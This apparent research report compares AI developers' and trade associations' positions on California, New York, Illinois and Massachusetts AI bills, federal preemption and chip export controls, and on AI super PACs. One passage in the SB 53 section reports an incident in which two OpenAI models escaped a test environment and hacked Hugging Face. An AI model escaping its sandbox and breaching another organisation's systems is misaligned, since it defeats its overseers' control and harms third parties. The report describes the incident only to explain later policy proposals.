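SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. The full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

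An earlier version was much stricter. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of September 11, 2025. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

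The same analysis lists Anthropic as a registered supporter of the bill. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce registered as "oppose unless amended," while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. The list of opponents also includes a "Business Software Association." This is probably BSA, which OpenAI had joined the year before, but an analyst should confirm the name before recording a gap.

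Anthropic (2025) announced its endorsement on September 8, three days after the date of the amended text. It was not among the supporters listed in July, when the committee proposed adding audits. Its +2 therefore applies to a bill without audits and does not show whether the company would have supported the stricter version. Anthropic supported audits in Illinois the following year.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear on either list. OpenAI did write to Newsom on August 11, 2025, asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter did not mention SB 53 or oppose any bill.

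*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as a former opponent of SB 53. That may fairly describe its lobbying, but the letter alone does not establish it. A strict coder would leave OpenAI's entry blank, while one who read the letter as a request to amend SB 53 would enter −1. The request could have mattered a great deal, because it would have let signing the EU code replace compliance with California's rules. The September text let a state office accept federal rules as a substitute, but only if they were at least as strict as SB 53.

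By June 2026, OpenAI supported California's law. On August 21, it asked the state to strengthen the law. According to Constantin, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law.

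The request followed an incident in July in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the hack, though California's law did not require it to. OpenAI's proposed amendment was fairly narrow, covering conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

The law might have covered the hack if legislators had kept the bill's July 2025 text, which defined reportable incidents to include losing control of a model in a way that damaged "rights in money or property." By September, loss of control counted only if it caused death or bodily injury. Legislators made this change, among others, to satisfy opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had complained that the bill's definitions of incidents were too broad. A year later, OpenAI asked California to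 cover some of the incidents that industry lobbying had helped exclude.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, far more than under SB 53.

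CCIA and Tech:NYC each score −2 because they asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the act. According to the Future of Life Institute, they argued that it was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. The AI Alliance scores −1 because it objected to the act's scope and approach in a letter to state leaders.

Google paid Tech:NYC in 2025, and Meta was a member of CCIA, so both companies funded opposition to the act. The institute's record of the dispute contains no statement by either company in its own name.

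Anthropic's entry is also blank. Jack Clark, one of its founders, criticized the act on X in June 2025, partly because he thought it could put smaller companies at risk, but he wrote that Anthropic had no official position. The company might also have disliked the act's reporting deadline, since it had asked California in 2024 to replace a 72-hour deadline with 15 days, but that request was about a different bill and doesn't establish a position on this one.

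New York later enacted the act, and OpenAI expressed support for the state's law in June 2026. That does not show whether OpenAI supported the 2025 bill while CCIA was seeking a veto.

### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut's SB 5 is an AI law that covers much more than the most advanced models. It provides for a study of audits but does not require audits.

CCIA opposed SB 5 at a hearing on March 4, 2026 and requested a veto on May 7, according to Broadband Breakfast. It warned that the bill could create "a fragmented regulatory environment." Governor Ned Lamont signed it. We found no developer's position on the bill, so we cannot use it to compare a developer's position with CCIA's.

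Illinois SB 315, the audit law described earlier, is further evidence of a gap because OpenAI and Anthropic supported it while TechNet, CCIA and NetChoice objected. NetChoice's letter scores −2 because the group asked the governor for a veto and offered a narrower option as a fallback, but a coder could reasonably enter −1.

### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development.

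The Massachusetts proposal divided developers that had agreed on the Illinois bill. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country," according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). OpenAI preferred the Illinois approach and warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers feared. The Information reported that Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the proposal. Google's code of −1 is provisional without a letter or statement from the company.

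The difference between the Illinois and Massachusetts reviews helps reconcile OpenAI's positions in the two states. Illinois auditors check once a year whether a developer is following its own safety rules and making the disclosures the law requires. Massachusetts evaluators would judge how dangerous a model is, regardless of the developer's own rules. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audits to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

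His objection has some merit, since a thorough evaluation takes expert time and access to the model. But an annual check that a company follows its own rules would not show whether those rules were too weak. Support for "third-party audits" can therefore mean support for requiring either the evaluation or the annual check, and coders should record which.

The proposal may not become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version contains no AI provisions and that the two chambers have been negotiating since July 30. The bill will die if they do not agree by January 5, 2027. We found no trade association position on the AI provisions, so the split among developers does not yet show a gap between any developer and a group it funds.

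### The positions side by side

The table gives each organization's latest known position on each bill. A dash means that no position has turned up.

| Organization | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Connecticut SB 5 | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +1 (Aug. 2024) | +2 (Sept. 2025) | – | – | +2 (May 2026) | +2 (Aug. 2026) |
| OpenAI | −2 (Aug. 2024) | Blank or −1 (Aug. 2025) | – | – | +2 (May 2026) | −1 (Aug. 2026) |
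| Google | −1 (2024) | – | – | – | – | −1, provisional (2026) |
| Meta | −1 (June 2024) | – | – | – | – | – |
| CCIA | −2 (Sept. 2024) | −1 (Sept. 2025) | −2 (June 2025) | −2 (May 2026) | −2 (June 2026) | – |
| TechNet | −2 (Sept. 2024) | −1 (Sept. 2025) | – | – | −1 (May 2026) | – |
| NetChoice | −2 (Aug. 2024) | – | – | – | −2 (2026) | – |
| Chamber of Progress | −2 (Apr. 2024) | −2 (Sept. 2025) | – | – | −2 (2026) | – |
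| Tech:NYC | – | – | −2 (2025) | – | – | – |
| AI Alliance | −1 (2024) | – | −1 (2025) | – | – | – |

None of the associations supported any of these bills. The developers' record is more mixed, but Google and Meta have hardly any entries after 2024. They may have stopped writing letters under their own names, or their later letters may be harder to find.

### The associations' arguments, and which developers shared them

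The associations most often argued that states should not regulate frontier AI separately. They said that developers sell the same model nationwide, so each new state law adds to their compliance work, and that the most serious risks cross state borders. In 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition called these risks "global issues warranting federal solutions" and pointed out that the Biden administration was already acting. OpenAI agreed and added that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts. Google also warned of fragmented regulation.

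Anthropic also prefers federal rules. Amodei wrote that a uniform federal approach was better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. The disagreement is over what states should do in the meantime. Anthropic's case for state action has grown stronger since 2024, because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law.

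The associations are right that state rules differ. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York's 2025 bill gave them 72 hours. But a developer could meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The letters contain no example of a stronger conflict, in which one state requires something that another prohibits.

Another common complaint was that the bills were vague. The coalition pointed out that SB 1047's definition of "critical harms" covered automated phishing as well as weapons of mass destruction. It also asked how a developer could show "reasonable care" if it could not rule out misuse by someone else years later. Meta also objected to the lack of existing standards. Anthropic shared part of this concern, writing in July 2024 that the proposed state agency had a "broad yet vague" mandate in a field without established best practices.

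Legislators responded to some of these complaints. After the coalition objected that SB 53 used three overlapping terms for dangerous events, they merged two of the definitions. The coalition acknowledged the improvements but still opposed the bill unless legislators made further changes. It asked for stronger protection of trade secrets, lower fines for paperwork errors and 60 days to correct violations. Legislators could have granted these specific requests, so "oppose unless amended" seems a fair description of the coalition's position on SB 53. On SB 1047, by contrast, the coalition said no amendment could help.

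The sharpest disagreement was over responsibility for misuse. The coalition compared SB 1047 to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car with the engine. If someone retrained a model on data about biological weapons, for example, the original developer could be liable for the result. Anthropic accepted that courts should not blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on its laptop. But it argued that AI developers, unlike laptop makers, can train their products to refuse to help, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

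The better analogy depends on how well a developer's safeguards survive changes by others. If retraining a model easily removes them, the engine analogy is stronger, especially for models that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic's argument is more convincing when the developer controls access to the model, because the developer can then do much more to prevent misuse. This difference helps explain why companies and groups that favor open-source AI objected so strongly to SB 1047.

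The associations also said that SB 1047 would hurt small firms. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) argued that startups and researchers could lose access to the advanced models they build on, even if the law did not regulate them directly. CalMatters (2024) reported similar arguments about startups and open-source tools from opponents including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wiener replied that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million to train a model or $10 million to fine-tune one (Ghaffary, 2024). His reply answers the claim that startups would have to comply, but not the claim that larger companies might release fewer models for them to use.

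A year later, the coalition criticized SB 53 for focusing on large companies. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that small firms can build powerful and risky models, and argued that the law should apply according to a model's risk instead of its developer's size. This was consistent with its 2024 complaint that SB 1047 treated size as a measure of risk. The expert group Newsom had appointed also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. But regulating by risk would bring some small firms under the law, which is hard to reconcile with the coalition's concern about burdening them.

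NetChoice questioned whether the risks were real, calling the mass-casualty attacks that SB 1047 aimed to prevent "theoretical" and saying nobody had used these models to carry one out. Anthropic replied to this kind of argument in its letter to Newsom, warning that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. The Hugging Face hack later showed that advanced models could cause serious trouble without human direction, but it did not show whether they could help someone kill large numbers of people.

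The coalition's July 2025 letter on SB 53 contains a hint that its members disagreed. In one heading, the coalition referred to "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and urged the legislature to avoid giving some companies an advantage over others. The section covered incident reporting, transparency reports and who is responsible when someone modifies a model, but it did not identify which companies held which views. The heading is evidence for the compromise explanation, because the associations openly told legislators that the industry was divided.

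### A gap score for Anthropic

Anthropic has positions on four of the six measures, more than any other developer, so it is the best candidate for the gap formula described earlier. The formula also requires proof of membership at the time of each bill. The only dated records of Anthropic's membership, from Axios and Reuters, show it in ITI between March and September 2026, but ITI has no known position on any of these bills. TechNet has positions on three of them, but its announcement that Anthropic had joined is undated.

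Anthropic and OpenAI have no score when only confirmed memberships are counted. Google's memberships are better documented, but it has stated positions on only two of the bills.

A provisional score is possible if the analyst assumes that Anthropic belonged to TechNet throughout the period:

| Bill | Anthropic | TechNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | +1 | −2 | 3 |
| SB 53 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Illinois SB 315 | +2 | −1 | 3 |

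The average gap is 3.0 out of 4 and covers three of the six bills. Removing any one bill leaves the average unchanged. Scoring SB 1047 by Anthropic's first letter (−1) instead of its second (+1) would lower the average to 2.3.

Counting silence as neutral changes the result much more. Every blank becomes a 0, so all six measures count. ITI is also counted for the three measures from 2026, when its membership is confirmed. On SB 315, the average of TechNet's −1 and ITI's 0 is −0.5, which reduces the gap to 2.5. The Massachusetts gap is 2, and the gaps on the RAISE Act and Connecticut's SB 5 are 0. The average gap is then (3 + 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 1.75.

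Doubling the weight of board seats changes nothing, because there is no evidence that Anthropic had one.

| Method | Confirmed memberships only | TechNet membership assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Silence left blank | No score (0 bills) | 3.0 (3 bills) |
| Silence counted as neutral | 1.3 (3 bills) | 1.75 (6 bills) |
| Board seats weighted double, silence left blank | No score (0 bills) | 3.0 (3 bills) |

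A seat on TechNet's board would not have changed the 3.0 average, because TechNet is the only association in that calculation and its weight cancels out. If silence counts as neutral, the seat would raise the average only from 1.75 to 1.78.

The apparently moderate gap of 1.3 in the first column comes entirely from treating ITI as neutral on three bills, when there is no evidence of its views on them.

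Under the same TechNet assumption, OpenAI has a gap of 0 on SB 1047 and 3 on SB 315, so its average of 1.5 doesn't show that its position changed. For both developers, dated proof of TechNet membership would improve the result far more than better weights would.

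## Federal preemption, chip export controls and Anthropic's departure from a trade association

Anthropic and ITI disagreed in the congressional fight over chip exports, and Anthropic left the association over it. On the state bills, Anthropic had no such disagreement with any association it was definitely a member of. Developers and associations have also disagreed in Congress over preemption, but their positions on it are harder to determine.

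### From the moratorium to a federal floor

In spring 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's version would instead have required states to pause their AI regulations if they wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025).

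Supporters described the new version in very different ways. In statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, the US Chamber of Commerce backed a "10-year moratorium," and the Consumer Technology Association asked senators to preserve it. ITI praised the $500 million and called for "a predictable national framework." As quoted, ITI did not mention that states would have to suspend their laws to get the money, so someone who read only its statement might have thought it was asking for infrastructure spending. Its code is still +2 because it urged Congress to prioritize the provision.

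The Senate Commerce Committee also published two lists of supporters. *List of Supporting Organizations* almost certainly concerns the budget provision, because it includes every organization quoted in the release on that provision, though it has no heading that names a proposal. *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* covers a policy framework and the SANDBOX Act, both from the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz. The SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations, so appearing on this list is weak evidence of a position on state laws.

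| Organization | Budget provision | Cruz's framework and SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Listed | Not listed |
| Meta | Listed | Listed |
| Microsoft | Not listed | Listed |
| Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed |
| ITI, NetChoice, SIIA, TechNet, US Chamber of Commerce | Listed | Listed |
| CCIA | Not listed | Not listed |

On the budget provision, Google has no gap with NetChoice, SIIA or the US Chamber of Commerce, all of which it paid in 2025. They agreed on pausing state AI laws when no federal law was ready to replace them, which shows why readers can't infer anything about safety policy from a low gap. Google's code is provisional because the committee compiled the list and may have left out conditions that Google attached.

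A company's absence from the list does not show that it opposed the provision. OpenAI, for example, had urged the White House to support preemption earlier that year.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium, which its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called "too blunt an instrument." The company wrote that transparency rules should ideally come from a single national standard, but that it would oppose stopping states from acting "if the federal government fails to act." ITI and TechNet supported the moratorium, which would be a four-point gap if Anthropic had belonged to either in mid-2025, but no dated record shows that it did. Anthropic was an ITI member by March 2026, so it either stayed after ITI backed the moratorium or joined afterward, and the disagreement over preemption evidently did not keep it out.

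After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Senate had rejected a similar funding condition in July.

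On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the proposal showed the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI, and warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association also applauded the proposal. No developer's position on the order or the proposal has been found, so developers' views on them cannot be compared with those of the trade groups.

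The next federal proposals paired preemption with duties for developers. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that covered transparency and audits as well as preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Companies that wanted to keep the override longer would have had to return to Congress and bargain for it, whereas under a ten-year moratorium they could have simply waited.

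The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. It would set national rules on transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Under the July version, developers would accept these federal duties in exchange for a bar on states adding their own on the same subjects. Trahan's November switch to floor preemption would keep the federal duties but let states add to them.

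The bill's prospects are poor for now. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred it to two committees on July 23, and the bill will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that bipartisan Senate talks on a separate safety bill had run into disagreements over how far it should go.

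Developers and associations have taken few public positions on the FRONTIER Act. In a July 28 press release, Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the bill, but not CCIA. This is weak evidence that CCIA opposes it, because sponsors' press releases quote only some supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic have described the kind of federal law that would justify preemption, but coders should leave both companies' positions on the bill blank until they find a statement about the bill itself.

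### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA's basic argument is that one set of rules is cheaper to follow than many, and that companies will adopt AI faster if they face fewer sets of rules. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, quantified this argument in the $600 billion estimate he published in November 2025.

About 94% of the total is extra tax revenue rather than savings in the ordinary sense. The government would collect that revenue only if, as CCIA expects, state laws slowed businesses' use of AI, preemption removed that drag, and faster adoption raised productivity enough to produce much more taxable income. If the effect on tax revenue were half as large, the total would fall to about $320 billion. With no effect, it would be about $39 billion.

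Federal revenue is usually around 17% of national output, so $561 billion in revenue would require roughly $3.3 trillion in additional output by 2035. AI is useful enough to make that possible, but it is a large gain to attribute to the absence of state laws.

The estimate is even less useful for judging frontier safety laws, because it concerns state AI laws in general. Of the 131 AI bills that states enacted in 2025, only a few regulated how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. A hospital's decision to use AI is much more likely to depend on a state's rules for medical software than on whether OpenAI has to publish a safety framework. Congress could leave SB 315 in place and still override the state laws that most affect adoption.

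The estimate also covers only the federal budget. If a state law prevented an accident, the estimate would include the benefit only if the accident would have cost the federal government money. And the savings would depend on what replaced the state laws, since a strict federal law could slow adoption too.

### Do they disagree about aims or about sequence?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the associations all say they want national rules. They might therefore disagree only about whether to impose federal duties or end state ones first.

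If the only disagreement were over whether preemption or binding duties should come first, a bill that enacted both at once should satisfy everyone. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was close to such a bill, and support from CCIA, ITI or TechNet would have been strong evidence that they accepted that exchange. No such support has turned up. An association could have good reasons to hold back, such as disliking the details of the audits, but it could still say which duties it would accept. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the industry would accept audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections in exchange for preemption.

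In his June testimony for ITI, Flynn asked Congress to increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that assesses advanced models, and to establish it in law. This is a substantive safety proposal that developers who support government testing would probably welcome. But funding a testing center does not require any developer to submit a model or fix problems found in testing.

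A disagreement about the order of steps can also become a disagreement about aims if the wait between them is long enough. When Anthropic supported SB 1047, it warned that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. A ten-year pause on state laws, with no federal rules attached, would have covered that whole period. A company that took that warning seriously could not treat such a pause as a minor change in timing. The order also affects the final terms, because companies already free of state laws have less reason to accept federal ones.

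OpenAI is closer than Anthropic to the associations' position on preemption, because it argued for preemption before it backed the state laws. It later added the condition that a comprehensive federal framework be in place, which still separates it from the groups that supported the 2025 provision. Anthropic's stated position is further from the associations', although the bill it circulated in October 2026 would have overridden state laws in return for fairly weak federal duties.

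The switch to floor preemption offers a clearer test. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, so neither should object much to a federal law that leaves it in force. An association that mainly wants uniform rules would have to oppose the new version, even if it accepted every duty the law imposed. The association and the developers would then have an honest disagreement about aims, since uniformity is valuable to companies that operate in every state.

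### The three chip bills

The dispute between Anthropic and ITI concerned the computer chips used to train and run AI models. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. Three bills would strengthen those restrictions, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all of them by wide margins in early 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills.

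| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote | ITI's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China for a set period, and let Congress review other export licenses | 42–2 | Congress should not set export limits in law for years at a time |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track the location of exported AI chips, to prevent smuggling | 42–0 | Chinese rivals could advertise chips without tracking |
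| MATCH Act | Push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | 36–8 | It would hurt American companies in global markets |

ITI had opposed parts of this agenda long before Anthropic left. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) criticized the Chip Security Act and an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, and asked instead for more money for the office that enforces export controls. ITI noted in a footnote that the letter gave members' "collective opinions" and "not the position of any one company." Flynn repeated the criticism of the Chip Security Act in Senate testimony in June 2026. He also praised ITI members for using advanced models to improve cybersecurity and cited Anthropic's project as an example.

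ITI's position on the MATCH Act is less straightforward. Flynn told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment work poorly unless allies adopt them too, and offered to help Congress pursue such controls. ITI then asked Congress to drop the MATCH Act, which is designed to get allies to adopt them. The two positions are compatible if ITI prefers negotiation to legal pressure. The bill's text had also changed, and American Compass describes the Senate version as stronger than the one that passed the House committee.

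Anthropic had also long supported export controls. In 2025, its *Securing America's Compute Advantage* called for stricter rules and described smugglers who had packed chips with live lobsters. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that this position put the company at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia. In February 2026, Dario Amodei met senators from both parties to discuss chip limits, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). They included Elizabeth Warren, who was working on a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

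By mid-July, a package of Senate amendments was set to add the three bills to the annual defense bill. *Tech*, a news report reposted by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026), described "significant opposition in the tech industry" to all three. It also reported that the Senate version shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months.

In September, ITI wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees and asked them to remove the bills. It called 18 months "an eternity." Axios reported that Anthropic then ended its membership over ITI's efforts to block the bills. An ITI spokesperson replied that the letter reflected "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" and that its members agreed the bills "undermine the American tech stack."

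ITI's reply plausibly describes most of its members, but they cannot all have been "aligned" while Anthropic belonged to the association. ITI represents 80 companies, including Nvidia, which sells the chips in question. Under the weighted average described earlier, if Anthropic stood at +2 and every other member at −2, Anthropic would have had to supply half of all the lobbying effort inside ITI to make the association neutral.

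The statement also makes a claim about other developers that were members, including Google and OpenAI, and a reader could easily conclude that both opposed the bills. A coder should leave both companies' positions blank. Still, a member's silence is somewhat more informative when the association has publicly said its members agree than when it has only written an ordinary letter.

### What became of the bills

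The effort to pass the bills continued after ITI's letter. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

Support for export limits then grew because of events unrelated to ITI or Anthropic. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in November on a scandal involving Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting China's access. Lawmakers were by then pressing for at least four bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers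 abroad. ITI had asked in 2025 for changes to an earlier version of that act.

As of December 7, Congress had not passed the three bills. Senator Banks was still urging the Senate to approve export controls in the defense bill, days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified at a hearing on the subject, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). If the bills become law, it will be hard to say whether Anthropic's departure helped, because they had strong bipartisan support before Anthropic left and the Megaspeed scandal probably won them more votes than the departure did.

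### What leaving ITI proves

On the −2 to +2 scale, Anthropic scores +2 on each of the three bills and ITI scores −2, the largest possible gap. Anthropic was clearly an ITI member at the time, and this is the best-documented gap for Anthropic so far. The analyst should still count it as one disagreement rather than three, because ITI opposed all the bills in a single letter and for similar reasons.

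Leaving a trade association is stronger evidence of a company's priorities than a blog post. When Anthropic left ITI, it gave up a seat among companies it works with and an ally in Washington. ITI had supported it in the Pentagon dispute earlier that year, warning that a supply-chain risk designation could threaten the military's access to the best products, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned' about declaring Anthropic* (2026). Other companies have left associations over climate policy, and CVS left the US Chamber of Commerce over tobacco, but few had received this kind of help so soon before leaving.

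Anthropic gave up less by leaving than it might seem. It saved its dues, and CCIA's court briefs had shown that other associations might still help it. Its position on chip exports was also popular. In a December survey reported by IANS, 57% of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, while 36% opposed them. That popularity gave Anthropic a reason to make the disagreement public, as Toenshoff's theory predicts.

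Anthropic also stood to gain from the bills. With fewer advanced chips, its Chinese competitors would find it harder to catch up. According to American Compass, the AI OVERWATCH Act would also allow some exports only if they did not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers, and Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power. This doesn't show that its national security argument is insincere. Amodei has made that argument for years, and a company can believe in a policy that also helps its business. But the departure doesn't show which motive mattered more, because both gave Anthropic a reason to leave.

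A better test would be a bill that cost Anthropic money. SB 315 is the nearest example, because it requires Anthropic to hire outside auditors. TechNet objected to those audits in May, and there is no report that Anthropic left TechNet. This may mean that Anthropic will break with an association over limits on its competitors but not over safety duties of its own, though the cases differ in other ways. TechNet criticized one part of a state bill that passed anyway, while ITI tried to remove three whole bills from a package that was likely to become law. TechNet was also supporting Anthropic in court at the time, and Anthropic may not have been a paying member.

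The timing favors a simpler explanation. ITI had opposed the Chip Security Act since at least September 2025 and repeated its objections at a Senate hearing while Anthropic was a member. Anthropic left only when ITI tried to remove the bill from legislation that Congress passes every year. It may have tolerated the disagreement until ITI's lobbying seemed likely to succeed, or it may have argued its case internally during those months. ITI's public position did not soften, so if Anthropic stayed to moderate the group, it apparently had little effect.

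The spokesperson said ITI's letter showed "widespread support" across the technology sector and broader business, which suggests that other groups endorsed it. If TechNet or another association that Anthropic pays was among them, Anthropic left one opponent of the bills while continuing to fund another. Comparing the letter's signatories with a dated list of Anthropic's remaining memberships would test whether the departure reflects a general rule about which associations the company is willing to fund.

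## Super PACs, advocacy nonprofits and think tanks at arm's length from developers

Anthropic paid its ITI dues with company money, so its link to ITI's lobbying was clear. The political groups that fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections are harder to connect to developers. Some took money from a developer, others took it from a developer's executives or investors, and one coalition recruited members without telling them who funded it.

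### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. When the super PAC launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among those putting $100 million behind it. Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in OpenAI.

Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republican candidates, and Think Big, which supports Democratic ones. It also funds Build American AI, an advocacy nonprofit that has campaigned for federal preemption of state AI laws.

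Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million. Sources disagree about how much came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed $50 million from the firm and $25 million from each founder. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, put the group's total receipts at $125 million, which equals those contributions plus the Brockmans'. But Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, a Reuters report, counted $50 million from the firm and its founders combined.

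The lower figure fits the group's bank balance better. Koltai reported that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, so receipts of $125 million would have left about $73 million. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) put its balance at $31.5 million at the end of June. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the group and its affiliates together had just over $20 million, and that the group had raised nothing in the previous quarter.

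Campaign Legal Center may have counted one $50 million gift twice, once under the firm's name and once split between its founders. If so, the center's later estimate that AI companies and donors gave more than $180 million may also be too high.

### OpenAI's statement and the role of Chris Lehane

OpenAI said in its June 1 statement that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal and that the company "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations." It also said that groups advocating on AI should be honest about whom they represent.

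Transformer replied that OpenAI had left out the role of Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Lehane advised on creating Leading the Future and its affiliates. People in AI policy circles also believed that he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, but the lack of a denial is weak evidence that the rumor is true. OpenAI said Lehane was consulted while the group was being set up and had no current involvement.

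OpenAI's statement and Transformer's account can both be true, because OpenAI wrote in the present tense and Lehane could have helped design the group in 2025 without directing it in 2026. But many readers of the statement would have assumed that OpenAI had never been involved, and a sentence about Lehane would have corrected that.

The dispute over whether OpenAI funded Build American AI is harder to resolve. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say," but that they dealt with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt. Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, answered that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received OpenAI money, and that Vlasto and Moffatt made all the decisions. OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to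 Build American AI.

Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. That would fit Hunt's denial that the company had paid. OpenAI's reply would also be accurate if the Brockmans' money reached Build American AI only through Leading the Future. The shorthand would not explain Leamer's remark that the funders had a say, which Hunt's answer contradicts. Payment records could show whether OpenAI gave money, but only internal messages or a firsthand account could show whether anyone at OpenAI influenced the group's decisions.

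### Staff pressure and the second $25 million

OpenAI employees had been complaining about Leading the Future before the company published its statement. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group, according to Transformer. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for staff on June 1.

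Ten days later, Brockman told staff that he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time." In a Slack message obtained by the *New York Times*, he wrote that he felt terrible that the group "keeps reflecting on the company." Leading the Future had previously said the couple would give $50 million in total, half of it in 2026. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman never announced the change publicly, and the *Times* revealed it on September 30.

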